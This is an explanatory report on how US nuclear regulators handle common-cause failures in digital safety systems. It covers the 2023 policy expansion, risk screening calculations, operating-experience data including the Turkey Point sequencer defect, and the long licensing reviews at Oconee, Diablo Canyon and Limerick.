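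An owner may also show that a particular common-cause failure needs no further analysis. One way is to build enough diversity into the digital system itself that each part can perform the safety function without the other. Another is to test every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program's logic. As the earlier example of four sensors showed, such testing is realistic only for very simple devices.

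The owner can also propose another technique, such as a watchdog timer, which puts the equipment in its safe state if the computer stops responding. The staff included this example at the industry's request. A watchdog can catch a computer that has frozen, but not one that keeps running and calculates the wrong answer. Preckshot had also warned that watchdogs are hard to make reliable.

For any such technique, the applicant must identify the causes of failure it addresses, explain how it deals with them and give the technical basis for believing it works. These requirements resemble those of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A research report on safety cases for digital systems appeared in 2025.

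### The 2023 expansion

The 1993 policy required a plant to have a diverse means of protection if a common-cause failure could disable an important safety function, however rare the accident. In August 2022 the NRC staff, in the paper that Dorman signed, asked the commissioners to allow a risk-informed alternative. They cited better methods for designing digital systems and more mature methods for estimating accident risk.

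In a 2022 letter on the staff's paper, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the proposal reasonable. Its members described ways software can fail that analog equipment does not, such as a processor that locks up silently or a program that does not finish all its safety tasks within its time cycle. They wanted operators to keep a manual backup that does not depend on software, and asked the commissioners to make clear that any part of the 1993 policy that the new policy left unchanged would still apply.

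The commissioners approved the expansion, with edits, on May 25, 2023. Veil (2023) sent the new text to NRC staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* and confirmed that the unchanged parts of the old policy remained in force, including the commissioners' statement that the diverse displays and controls do not have to be hardwired.

Applicants may now analyze a common-cause failure with best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach or both. They must show that they can reasonably prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that it is not "risk significant". If it is risk significant, and they cannot show that other measures are adequate, they must still provide a diverse backup, which may be automatic or manual as long as it acts in time.

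The commissioners allowed more flexibility than the staff on the fourth point, which requires separate manual controls. In 2022 the industry had asked for a risk-informed version of this requirement. The staff had called that impractical, saying that without such controls operators could not perform the critical functions by hand after a digital failure. The commissioners' edits to the staff's text, shown in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, let an applicant propose a different approach if the plant design has "a commensurate level of safety".

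### Why the staff accept a probability of 1 but not 1 in 10,000

In a risk-informed application, the owner uses a computer model of the plant to estimate the yearly chance of an accident that damages the core (the core damage frequency) and of a large, early release of radioactive material. A common-cause failure is not risk significant if it adds less than 1 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage and less than 1 in 10 million to the yearly chance of such a release. The application must also satisfy the NRC's broader principles for risk-informed decisions, including sufficient safety margins.

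The usual method is a bounding calculation, which assumes that the software failure is certain and compares the result with a model in which it never happens:

added core damage frequency = accidents per year that need the system × chance that the other defenses also fail

The probabilities in the table below are invented for illustration, except for the frequency of a large pipe break, which is the low end of the range that the staff gave for pipe breaks in 1993.

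| Function lost | Accidents per year | Chance that other defenses fail | Chance of software failure | Added core damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip after ordinary upsets | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | Certain | 5 in 1,000 |
| Emergency cooling after a large pipe break | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | Certain | 5 in 10 million |
| Reactor trip after ordinary upsets | 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million |

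If the operators are the only other defense, the risk from losing the automatic trip is 5,000 times the threshold, so the owner would need another way to shut the reactor down. The risk from losing emergency cooling after a large pipe break is below the threshold, even assuming the software never works. If one in ten of these core-damage accidents led to a large early release, the added release frequency would be 5 in 100 million, which also passes.

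Large breaks leave operators the least time to step in, so the new policy helps most where the old one was hardest to satisfy. But the result depends heavily on how rare the accident is. At one break in 1,000 years, the high end of the staff's 1993 range, the same system would exceed the threshold by a factor of 50.

In the third case, the owner claims that the software fails only once in 10,000 demands, which gives the same reassuring figure as the pipe break. All the improvement over the first case comes from that claim. To support it, the owner would need the long run of realistic, failure-free tests described earlier. In 2022 the NRC staff gave another reason for doubt besides the lack of experience: plant risk models were not detailed enough to compare how much different design techniques reduce risk. The staff therefore said they could not approve an application for one of the most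 important systems if the application relied on design techniques to make the software failure less likely.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, objected that assuming a failure probability of 1 could distort results, especially when the risk model already makes pessimistic assumptions about fires. That objection is fair if the results are used to rank a plant's real risks. For a screening test, the assumption is useful because the result does not depend on an unknown failure probability. The NRC kept the approach but gave reviewers some discretion to accept a conservative value below 1, with technical justification. The staff also allowed for realistic estimates if future experience makes them credible.

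### The industry's case against diverse backups

A diverse backup gives owners a second system to design, buy, test and maintain. Campbell (2022) made the NEI's case against the 1993 policy in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*. Campbell argued that the cost and complexity of diverse systems were keeping plants from replacing obsolete equipment with something more reliable, and that the staff's original worries about the lack of software experience and standards belonged to the early 1990s. Campbell also pointed out that Criterion 22 requires "design techniques", of which diversity is only an example.

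One utility had reported that reactor shutdowns linked to feedwater or turbine controls fell by between 74 and 95 percent after it upgraded to digital control systems. This is good evidence that digital equipment reduces everyday failures, but it is weak evidence about the rare failure of every redundant copy. Control systems run all the time, so their faults appear in use, while a protection system acts only in unusual events.

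The NEI's argument about requirements is stronger. Campbell cited research in which errors in system requirements were the leading contributor to the nuclear plant events studied. If a main system and its backup have the same mistaken requirements, both will do the wrong thing. But the objection applies mainly to a backup that does the same job as the main system. A backup that trips the reactor on a different measurement has partly different requirements, which is why Preckshot looked for different functions and signals as well as different code.

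Campbell also cited aviation experts who blamed the complexity that diverse systems add for errors that led to aircraft accidents. In a reactor, the main system and the backup may both send commands to the same pump or valve, so designers have to add logic that decides which command takes priority. Both systems share that logic, and NRC reviewers must check that it always puts safety functions first.

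An automatic backup can cause false actuations too, because either system can then shut the reactor down by itself, as in one-out-of-two voting. To limit this risk, the policy lets owners rely on equipment the plant already has, or on operators if they have enough time to act.

The NEI wanted owners to search a design for hazards and choose protections against them, instead of meeting a general requirement for diversity. Campbell described trials in which researchers gave engineers digital designs with defects that had caused real events or had surfaced late in a project. The engineers were not told about the defects, but they found them with methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions among a system's parts. Campbell added that the traditional assessment had not dealt effectively with some of these defects. The results support using hazard analysis,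 which Campbell recommended as a complement to diversity, but they do not establish that it finds every dangerous flaw, because the trials could count only defects that were already known.

The NEI's sample policy had three points and left out the requirement for independent controls in the control room. The commissioners kept that requirement but made it more flexible.

The argument resumed over the staff's draft of the new guidance, which said that if an applicant used hazard analysis to find the causes of common failure, someone should independently confirm that the analysis was "correct and complete". The NEI objected that no accident analysis meets that standard and that considering a sufficient range of hazards should be enough. The NRC responded that defense in depth and diversity are necessary because nobody can ensure that a design is completely free of common-cause failure. An applicant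 who wants less of them must therefore give reviewers some other reason for confidence. But the staff softened the wording in the final version, which drops the independent confirmation and requires applicants to demonstrate that the analysis is "sufficiently correct and complete".

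## How often has software disabled redundant safety equipment?

Reviews of American operating records since 1987 describe no accident in which a software error disabled every redundant copy of a safety system, but they do describe errors that were present in every copy. One of these, at the Turkey Point plant in Florida, twice stopped a safety pump from starting in 1994, and engineers understood the cause only after the second failure.

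### The records from 1997 to 2023

The most recent review is *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, by Tao Liu and Zhegang Ma of Idaho National Laboratory, which the NRC published in June 2026. A month later, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) summarized the work in a conference paper, *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*. The NRC wanted to know whether plants' own records could yield failure rates for digital equipment, including rates of common-cause failure.

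The researchers' first source was the licensee event reports that plants must send the NRC after significant failures and departures from the plant's design. They searched the 1,580 reports for 2016 to 2023 for words such as "digital", "software" and "CPU", and found 206 matches. After reading those, they confirmed 43 digital failures, 23 in hardware and 20 in software. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they give for each cause.

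| Class | Cause | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Design, manufacturing or installation | 8 |
| Hardware | Human error, such as poor maintenance or calibration | 7 |
| Hardware | Aging, wear and other faults inside a component | 5 |
| Hardware | Environment, such as electrical noise | 1 |
| Hardware | Other | 2 |
| Software | Design and modeling errors | 9 |
| Software | Incorrect logic settings | 5 |
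| Software | Wrong configuration or setpoint | 5 |
| Software | Inadequate procedure | 1 |

Only nine of the 43 events clearly involved a mistake in the software's design, the kind of error that worried regulators most. Half of the "software" events came from settings that somebody had chosen or entered wrongly. Those errors can still be harmful, because a technician who enters the same wrong setpoint in four channels creates a common cause of failure without any programming error.

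Most of the failures were also outside the systems that protect the reactor. Nine were in the digital controls of the main turbine and eight in the feedwater controls, compared with three in the reactor protection system and two in the engineered safety features actuation system. Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips in those years, or 5.6 percent. A trip shuts the reactor down, which is safer than failing to shut it down when needed.

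The digital share of all event reports rose from 1.37 percent in 2016 to 5.56 percent in 2023, mostly because the total number of reports fell by 60 percent. The number of digital events rose from five to eight, and three of those eight came from Vogtle 3 in Georgia, a new reactor that started up in 2023.

The second source was a database that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, keeps for its members. It includes many routine problems that plants don't have to report to the NRC. Liu and Ma began with 2,104 entries from 1997 to 2023 categorized as digital, cyber or instrumentation problems, and judged 636 of them to be potentially digital failures. Of these, 489 involved hardware and 178 involved software, including 31 that involved both. More than half of the 636 concerned radiation monitors or the plant's process computer. Liu and colleagues warn against treating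 frequency as a measure of risk, since many of these systems only monitor the plant or support other equipment.

The cause was unknown in 88.5 percent of the hardware events and 61.2 percent of the software events in the industry entries, and only 16 entries in 27 years listed a programming error. The yearly count fell from a peak of 57 in 2001 to two in 2023, which the NRC report suggests may reflect better design and maintenance. That explanation is doubtful, at least for 2023, because the search of the NRC's much narrower set of reports found eight digital failures that year. The industry database is supposed to be broader, so some failures must have been left out or filed under another heading.

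### What the counts leave out

Neither publication gives the number of common-cause failures among its events, and Liu and his colleagues do not give a failure rate. A rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times the equipment had to act, or by its hours of operation, and the databases do not consistently record either figure for digital devices. They also do not consistently identify the device that failed or show how many of the same type are in service. Analysts could use the figures for the pumps and valves that the digital equipment controls, but the calculation would then omit components that had never failed.

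The screening is also uncertain because a keyword search misses reports that use other words, and the classification of borderline cases depends on the reader. Liu and colleagues do not report how often two reviewers agreed. Older work suggests that reviewers' judgments can affect the results. In 1994 NRC staff counted 79 digital failure events from 1990 to 1993 and attributed 15 to electromagnetic interference. A later analysis that built on theirs counted 62 events and attributed only five to interference.

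Without data on common causes, analysts have to assume what share of failures they account for, and that assumption largely determines the result. The NRC report describes a 1998 calculation by Hassan and Vesely for a digital system that starts emergency cooling. Raising the assumed share of common-cause failures from 1 percent to 20 percent increased the system's calculated unavailability from 1.7 in a million to 42 in a million, about 25 times higher.

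### Earlier reviews

Several earlier reviews covered other periods, and two of them did count common causes.

| Reviewer | Years | Digital events | Finding on common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC staff | 1990–1993 | 79 | No count, but 30 software errors |
| Electric Power Research Institute | 1987–2006 | 322 | Common defects in 27 of 49 safety-related events, but no actual failure of a whole safety system |
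| Brookhaven National Laboratory | 2005–2016 | 97 | 18 potential or confirmed common-cause failures |
| Liu and colleagues, event reports | 2016–2023 | 43 | No count |
| Liu and colleagues, industry database | 1997–2023 | 636 | No count |

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research organization, published the most informative of these reviews in 2008. Its researchers identified 504 events and had enough documentation to evaluate 322. More than half of the safety-related events involved a common defect, meaning a weakness present in several redundant channels, but none was an actual common-cause failure of a whole safety system.

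Software design was a minor contributor to the safety-related events, behind hardware failures, human errors and poor procedures. The researchers linked one potential common-cause failure of a whole system to software. Under certain conditions, a flaw in an automatic self-test could have blocked the signals that start emergency cooling, although operators could have started it by hand. That description closely fits the fault at Turkey Point.

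Brookhaven's count of 18 also needs caution, because it combines "potential" and "confirmed" cases and software did not cause all of them. The NRC report gives two examples from safety-related systems. At Oconee 2 in 2011, valves that should have sealed off the containment failed to close because of an incorrect torque value. At Palo Verde 2 in Arizona in 2005, a hardware failure in the computers that help protect the core could have affected several redundant channels.

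### The load sequencers at Turkey Point

Turkey Point has two reactors, Units 3 and 4, and each has two trains of safety equipment. After an accident, starting all the pumps and fans in a train at once would overload the emergency diesel generator that may be supplying them. A device called a load sequencer therefore disconnects equipment that isn't needed and starts the rest in a fixed order. During an outage in 1990 and 1991, the plant's owner, Florida Power & Light, installed four new sequencers, all industrial computers running the same logic.

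The two reactors share four high-pressure pumps that inject water into a leaking reactor, and any two are enough. Each sequencer starts one of them. A signal from either reactor is supposed to start all four.

Each sequencer also tested itself. It ran through 15 simulated emergencies, about one an hour, then paused for an hour before starting again. If a real emergency signal arrived during a test, the test was supposed to stop so that the sequencer could respond. This sometimes failed, according to the company's account in the NRC's *Part 21 Report* (1995). In five of the simulated emergencies, the logic set a signal that blocked equipment from starting. If a real signal arrived more than 15 seconds into one of those tests, the test ended but the real signal kept the block in place, so the sequencer did not start the pumps it controlled.

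The inhibition was needed after a leak combined with a loss of outside power, so that operators could reset the emergency signal without disconnecting the pumps cooling the core. According to NRC inspectors, the designer accidentally applied the same logic to a leak without a loss of power. In the NRC's *Turkey Point Units 3 & 4 Sequencer Logic Defect*, a set of slides from a meeting with the agency, the company called the mistake a "subtle error".

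With the self-test running, each sequencer was unable to respond correctly to at least one signal for about five hours in every 16. The fault affected its response to an accident at its own reactor for four of those hours, and to an accident at the other reactor for one. It had no effect if outside power had also failed or if the self-test was off.

On November 3, 1994, with Unit 3 at full power and Unit 4 shut down for refueling, staff simulated an accident at Unit 4. One of Unit 3's injection pumps failed to start because its sequencer was in the one hour of 16 when it could not respond to the other reactor. The other pumps that should have started did. A manual test of the sequencer an hour later found nothing wrong, and neither did technicians who examined it until early afternoon. Engineers then studied the logic diagrams and reproduced the failure on an identical sequencer in the training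 center. By 3:45 p.m., staff had switched off the self-test on all four sequencers.

The same defect had almost certainly caused a failure six months earlier, in May 1994, when a false emergency signal at Unit 3 failed to start one of Unit 4's pumps. Investigators could not repeat the failure and attributed it to an intermittent fault. Once they knew about the defect, they could reproduce the failure at will.

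Several safeguards that should have caught the error had missed it:

- An independent verifier checked the detailed design and overlooked the interaction between the test and the emergency logic.
- The factory and pre-operational tests did not try real signals during every step of the self-test.
- Full tests of the emergency equipment in November 1992, May 1993 and May 1994 gave satisfactory results with the self-test running, presumably because the sequencers were in unaffected steps.
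- The NRC had warned plants in February 1993 about a related weakness at another plant, which came to light after a sequencer's automatic test failed. Florida Power & Light's response did not address the self-test.

Consultants the company later hired concluded that its verification plan had relied almost completely on testing, and that more analysis of the requirements and design would probably have exposed the flaw. They also found a second error. A pump that sprays cooling water into the containment might not start automatically if a signal of very high containment pressure arrived in a particular window of about 60 milliseconds. In June 1995, engineers checking the correction for the first two errors found a third. An emergency signal that arrived between 15.5 and 16 seconds after a loss of power could leave important electrical equipment disconnected, in some circumstances on all four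 sequencers.

### How close was it to an accident?

Turkey Point never needed its emergency cooling for a real leak while the defect was present. The sequencers did have to respond to real losses of power, including one on August 24, 1992, when Hurricane Andrew cut off power to both reactors and all four sequencers worked. The hurricane did not test the faulty part of the software, because the self-test was off at the time (it had been wearing out relays) and the defect would not have affected the response to a loss of power anyway.

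The company analyzed a large pipe break with all four sequencers blocked, which would have forced operators to start the pumps by hand. Westinghouse estimated that if they took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, the hottest fuel rod would get no hotter than 1,922 degrees Fahrenheit. If the rod heated at a pessimistic 6 degrees a second from then on, it would reach 2,192 degrees at the four-minute mark, just below the limit of 2,200.

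Six crews each ran three accident scenarios in the simulator. When outside power was available, the slowest took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to start all the available equipment. The company concluded that no core damage would be expected. But the margin is thin, and the crews were presumably alert to the problem, since they ran these exercises within two days of its discovery. During ordinary training that summer, crews had taken four to five minutes to finish lining up the equipment after a complete sequencer failure, although starting the injection pumps is only part of that job.

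The company also estimated that the yearly chance of core damage would have risen by 6.3 in a million if all four sequencers had been out of action all the time. Because the fault was present for about a third of the time at most, the company reduced this figure to 2.1 in a million, a 3.2 percent increase, and called it not significant for safety. The company considered its estimate conservative, but the defect would have counted as risk significant under the NRC's current risk-informed policy.

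The estimate was conservative partly because the four copies did not have to fail together. If the two sequencers at one reactor were running the same self-test step at the same time, both would have been blocked for a quarter of the time. If their cycles were unrelated, both would have been blocked for only one-sixteenth of the time. Differences in timing could therefore give computers with identical software some of the protection that different software would have given. The company made a similar argument about the 60-millisecond error. In past tests the two spray pumps had started 90 to 500 milliseconds apart, so the error was unlikely to affect both trains at once.

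During the same test on November 3, an operator also disabled two of the redundant injection pumps by putting their switches in a position that prevents automatic starting, apparently because of a misspoken or misheard instruction. A third pump was formally out of service because test equipment was attached to it. NRC inspectors found that the first two pumps stayed locked out for 2 hours and 39 minutes, through a shift change, because operators mistook the alarms for a normal part of the test.

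### Few failures or few opportunities?

This record could suggest that the NRC overstated the danger. In two decades of events, EPRI's researchers found no failure of a whole safety system from a shared digital cause. More of the software failures occurred in turbine or feedwater controls than in the systems that protect the reactor, and the worst well-documented defect left operators a way to recover. The researchers also pointed out that failure records are biased against digital equipment. They had anecdotal evidence that digital feedwater controls made plants much more reliable, but the databases seldom include such successes, while they do include several common-cause failures of those controls.

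Safety systems have had few opportunities to fail, which weakens this reading. Suppose every American reactor had a fully digital protection system from 2016 to 2023 and it worked in all of the roughly 340 unexpected trips. Under the statistical formula given earlier for software tests, 340 successes would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure probability is below about 1 in 114. In fact, few of those reactors had such a system, so the evidence is much weaker. Real demands for emergency cooling are even rarer than unexpected trips.

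EPRI's researchers raised the possibility that strict quality rules also kept the number of failures down, noting that designers keep safety systems simple and test them rigorously. If they are right, the low count is a reason to keep the rules and does not show what would happen without them.

A diverse backup limits the harm when the main software fails, but it does not prevent the failure, which the plant would still have to report. The small number of reported failures is therefore not evidence that the backups work or that they are unnecessary, though the requirement to have them may have kept the number low by discouraging owners from installing digital systems at all.

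The record supports one half of the regulators' argument better than the other. Turkey Point fully bears out the fear that ordinary checks would miss a flaw in every copy, and EPRI's 27 common defects suggest that shared flaws of all kinds occur often. There is less support for the fear that one event would trigger such a flaw everywhere at once. No American review describes this happening to a whole safety system, and at Turkey Point the copies would often have been out of step. But a count of failures omits shared flaws that no accident has yet triggered, and the defect at Turkey Point went unidentified for three years.

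Better records would reduce the uncertainty. The NRC report recommends that plants identify each digital device and record how often it has to act, so that analysts can calculate failure rates as they do for pumps and valves. For protection systems, ruling out a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would take about 70 years without a failure at the recent rate of unexpected trips, even if every reactor in the country had the same digital system.

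## How long did digital safety systems take to win approval, and why?

Few American reactors have a fully digital protection system, although owners have been able to choose approved equipment for a quarter of a century. In 2000, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC gave generic approval to several digital platforms for safety use, including Teleperm XS from the French company Areva and Common Q from Westinghouse. A platform is the standard set of processors, circuit cards and basic software on which a supplier builds each plant's system. Generic approval let an owner cite the NRC's earlier review and seek a license amendment for the parts specific to the plant.

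Another eleven years passed before an operating plant used one of these platforms both to shut down the reactor and to start its emergency systems. The NRC took between two and five years to review each of three large applications.

| Plant | Application | Approval | Length of review | Supplements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee | January 2008 | January 2010 | 2 years | 16 |
| Diablo Canyon | October 2011 | December 2016 | 5 years, 2 months | 21 |
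| Limerick | September 2022 | January 2026 | 3 years, 3 months | 30 |

### Oconee

Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina has three reactors, the first of which started up in 1973. Its analog protection equipment dated from the 1970s. Duke's management approved a digital replacement in 2003. Duke applied to the NRC in 2006 but withdrew the application, because the supplier was still designing the software and hardware specific to Oconee and the NRC wanted to review finished documents. Duke applied again in January 2008.

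The new system, built on Teleperm XS, keeps the plant's existing sensors and trip breakers and replaces the electronics between them. It shuts down the reactor when at least two of four channels call for a shutdown, and it starts emergency equipment when at least two channels in a set of three call for it. Both functions run on the same platform, so Duke also added diverse actuation systems for the high-pressure and low-pressure pumps that inject water into the reactor.

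During the two-year review, Duke submitted 142 documents and answered two rounds of formal questions. NRC auditors visited the plant, Areva's office in Georgia and, twice, its test field in Germany.

H. M. Hashemian, the head of an instrumentation company, wrote the account in Nuclear Engineering International and blamed the applicants, Duke and Areva, for most of the delay. They had not followed the NRC's long-established guidance on checking software or given reviewers enough information to judge their proposed alternatives. For example, Areva wanted to verify the software with a simulation tool that the NRC had never reviewed. The NRC would not accept the tool in place of the usual validation, but it agreed to rely on factory tests of the complete system to avoid delaying the review further.

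The NRC made the review harder by issuing new guidance partway through, and Duke was unsure how much detail the agency wanted. Teleperm XS had also changed since 2000, so the applicants had to describe all the changes before they could rely on the generic approval.

The NRC granted the amendment in January 2010 and left 40 items for its inspectors to check later. Duke installed the system at Unit 1 in April and May 2011, and scheduled the other two reactors for 2012 and 2013. Nuclear News' *Duke Upgrades to Digital I&C at Oconee* (2011) put the system's cost at $250 million.

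Some problems emerged only after the approval. Simulator training and system tests showed that the diverse backups changed how operators should run the equipment. The designers had also not fully considered how technicians would keep the protection working while testing the system with the reactor running. NRC reviewers missed this because they did not have the test procedures during the review.

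Bill Pitesa, a Duke executive on loan to the Nuclear Energy Institute, called the project a "decade-long process of approval and installation" in the NRC's *Briefing on Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2018), a public meeting with the commissioners. That fits the ten years from 2003 to 2013. He added that the system was "working magnificently".

### Diablo Canyon

Between 2006 and 2011 the NRC worked with the industry on clearer instructions for applicants. The resulting Interim Staff Guidance 06 specified which documents an owner should submit and when, and laid out an 18-month review. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) offered its Diablo Canyon plant in California as the pilot, and the NRC waived the review fees.

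The plant already had a digital system, the Eagle-21 equipment described earlier. PG&E wanted to replace it with two technologies, one that runs software on processors and one that uses programmable logic chips. The NRC approved the change on December 21, 2016, in *Diablo Canyon Power Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2016), after a review that took more than three times the planned 18 months. This was the slowest of the three reviews, and because it covered replacing one digital system with another, the move from analog to digital cannot explain the delay.

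By then PG&E no longer expected to run the plant for long. It had announced a joint proposal with labor and environmental groups in June 2016, and in August it asked the state for permission to retire the plant. According to PG&E's *Federal Regulator Completes Environmental Review of Diablo Canyon*, the plant was due to close in 2025 until California directed it to stay open through 2030. In 2016, then, PG&E could expect less than nine years of use from a new protection system. It is unclear whether PG&E ever installed the system.

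*Licensing Modifications to Digital Safety Systems* (NRC, 2017) describes the lessons NRC staff drew from the pilot. The guidance had sorted applications into three tiers by how closely they followed an already approved platform, but the tiers poorly predicted how much effort a review would take. That effort also depended on the project's scope, the design's complexity and whether the plant had a diverse backup. Documents were another difficulty, because suppliers revise them throughout a project and some don't exist until near the end.

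### Approval before final testing

Under the usual process, NRC staff ask what the supplier plans to do, how it will do it, whether it is following the plan, and finally whether the product is good enough. They judge the product from test reports, so the decision has to wait for factory acceptance testing, in which the supplier runs the complete system before shipping it to the plant.

By that time the owner has paid for the design, the software and most of the equipment without knowing whether it will be allowed to install them. Pitesa told the commissioners that this was too much risk for almost any utility. Frank Novak of the reactor supplier GE Hitachi said at the same meeting that under this process, approval could not come until the project would otherwise have been finished.

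In 2017 the staff still resisted earlier approval. They wrote that testing often led to significant design changes, which could invalidate a safety conclusion the agency had already issued. They also said that such a conclusion could not depend on conditions for later work. As a compromise, they suggested a letter telling the owner that the design appeared to meet the rules, without approving it.

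The NRC then went further than its staff had suggested. The second revision of Interim Staff Guidance 06 created an alternate review process for designs based on an approved platform. According to the ACRS, the owner submits fewer documents and receives approval before factory acceptance testing. Staff judge the design and the supplier's plans for carrying it out, and inspectors later check the work.

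The process does not remove the problem that the staff raised in 2017. If a test reveals a flaw and the correction departs from the approved design, the owner may have to return to the NRC. A later approval also does not guarantee that the review has found everything. The reviewers of Oconee's system had the factory test results and still missed problems that emerged during training and installation.

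According to NRC slides, the staff expected each of the first applications to be one complete submission that required no further questions, and to propose a one-for-one replacement like Oconee's. They had not planned for major changes to control rooms, or for owners who wanted to drop routine manual tests because the new equipment tests itself. More complicated projects were supposed to wait until the staff had learned from the simple ones.

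### Limerick

One of the complicated projects was at Limerick, a Pennsylvania plant whose two boiling-water reactors entered service in 1986 and 1990. Its reactor protection system was the first to go through the alternate process. The Department of Energy agreed in 2021 to share the cost of modernizing the reactors, and its Idaho National Laboratory helped with the planning. The owner, Constellation, applied to the NRC on September 26, 2022, and the agency accepted the application for review that December.

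According to the NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), the new plant protection system replaces six analog systems. They shut down the reactor, close off the pipes that lead out of it, start the emergency cooling, run a separate cooling pump when the reactor is cut off from its turbine, inject a neutron-absorbing liquid, and stop the pumps that circulate water through the core. The new system puts these functions on one platform, Common Q, which is the kind of integration that worried the NRC in the 1970s.

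Constellation is therefore also installing a diverse protection system on Ovation, a different platform that will run much of the plant's ordinary equipment. The two systems send commands to the pumps and valves through the same modules, which decide which command takes priority. These modules use programmable logic chips and run no software in operation. Because both systems depend on them, NRC staff separately examined whether a hidden design flaw could disable all the modules at once.

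The diversity rules required Constellation to assume that the Common Q software fails completely, so that none of the six functions happens automatically. Other automatic equipment could handle most of the accidents in the plant's safety analysis, and where operators had to act, they had at least ten minutes to do so. They could still shut down the reactor with buttons wired independently of the software. The analysis also covered ten kinds of false actuation, all of which required some operator action, and the NRC found the consequences acceptable.

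The review did not go as the designers of the alternate process had hoped. Constellation's first submission mistakenly included proprietary information in the parts meant for the public, and the company had to replace it a year later. The NRC did not publish its formal notice of the application until May 2024. Ten of the 30 supplements arrived in 2025, the last one three months before the decision. The application also included a redesigned control room and a request to drop several manual tests, and the staff had wanted to leave both for later.

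The NRC issued the amendments on January 2, 2026, while the supplier was still testing the software, and announced them on January 5. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report of Westinghouse Electric Company No. 99900404/2025-201* (2026) describes four visits during 2025, the last in early December, at which inspectors watched tests on successive versions of the software and found no violations. A license condition requires Constellation to finish testing critical hardware against earthquakes, harsh surroundings and electrical interference before Unit 1 restarts with the new system.

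Constellation (2026) gives the budget as $167 million and plans to install the equipment in phases while the reactors are shut down for refueling.

### What was each plant first to do?

The NRC described both Oconee and Limerick as firsts, sixteen years apart. The NRC (2010) announced Oconee as its first approval of an integrated digital system for both reactor protection and emergency actuation. It had previously approved digital equipment for single safety functions, such as isolating the steam and feedwater lines at Wolf Creek in Kansas.

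The NRC (2026) called Limerick the first operating plant it had authorized to replace several analog safety systems with "a single digital plant protection system" in a major retrofit. Oconee had also replaced two analog systems, and the NRC had described the result as integrated, so the difference is one of degree. But Oconee's protection and emergency systems remained recognizably separate, and its operators saw little change beyond some extra lights and digital readouts. Limerick merges six systems into one and moves its operators to screens.

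Other descriptions overstate how new the Limerick upgrade is. Constellation calls it the first large-scale demonstration of a digital safety upgrade at an operating American plant, which is hard to defend because Oconee's earlier $250 million project covered three reactors. The "1st" in RTO Insider's headline, *NRC Approves 1st Digital Conversion of Nuclear Plant Safety Controls* (2026), leaves out Oconee altogether.

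The NRC's wording also excludes reactors that were digital from the start. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024, have a Westinghouse protection system based on Common Q and a separate diverse actuation system. The NRC reviewed these systems as part of licensing a new plant, so the owner never had to decide whether replacing a working analog system was worth the trouble.

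### Why owners held back

Review times explain only part of the delay, since almost no owners applied. Thomas and Scarola (2018) reported in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, written for Idaho National Laboratory, that the difficulty of addressing digital common-cause failure had led some owners to defer upgrades and pay for costly maintenance instead. They did not say how many. They also argued for federal research on ways to qualify digital equipment, so they had some interest in presenting the barrier as serious.

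The NRC accepted that its own process was partly to blame. Kristine Svinicki, then its chairman, said at the 2018 meeting that all sides had been frustrated and that the complexity of the subject had at times left the agency "a little bit overwhelmed".

Novak offered the most useful comparison. GE Hitachi had sold a digital safety product, based on the same approved report, to several American plants, some before Interim Staff Guidance 06 and some after. Reviews of the same product took longer after the guidance, which suggests that the review process was responsible, although the plants differed and a supplier is not a neutral source. Novak attributed the longer reviews to closer scrutiny of how the supplier developed its software, not to the technical standards, which were largely the same in both periods.

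This scrutiny and the diversity requirement both exist because reviewers can't measure how often software will fail. In the cases that reached a decision, the backup seems to have been the smaller obstacle. Oconee and Limerick both included a backup, and Limerick could put its backup on a platform it was installing anyway. More of the recorded trouble concerned documents, test methods and the timing of the decision.

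The industry also had weaknesses. Power Magazine reported that many utilities had lost their design engineers when they consolidated staff, that training had not kept up with technology, and that project teams underestimated how much a digital system would affect connected equipment. Duke's withdrawn application and Constellation's mishandled one support the view that owners were often unprepared.

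Being first was also expensive. Hunton, England and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade* that the new process had improved matters, but that owners were still reluctant to be the first to use it for a reactor protection system because of the regulatory and financial risks they perceived. Consistent with this, PG&E had the fees for its pilot waived, and Constellation shared the costs of its pilot with the government. Each owner has a reason to wait for another to go first, because the first applicant pays to discover what reviewers will ask and later applicants can reuse the answers.

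Even with quick and certain approval, the savings may not have been large enough to justify the upgrade. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) gives figures, which Constellation described as illustrative, of $70 million to $120 million in capital costs for two reactors, more than $4 million in annual savings, and a payback period of 12 to 15 years. At $4 million a year, recovering even the lowest cost would take 17.5 years, so the shorter period must depend on additional savings, such as avoiding future price rises for old parts.

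The $167 million budget is 39 percent above the top of that range. Savings of $4 million a year would take about 42 years to recover it, while Limerick's licenses expire in 2044 and 2049. This calculation is pessimistic because the savings figure is a minimum, the budget may cover more work than the illustration did, and the government is paying part of the cost. But it shows why an owner without federal help, or with only a few years left on a license, might decline such a project. Pitesa expected interest in large digital projects to grow as owners applied to run their reactors for another 20 years.

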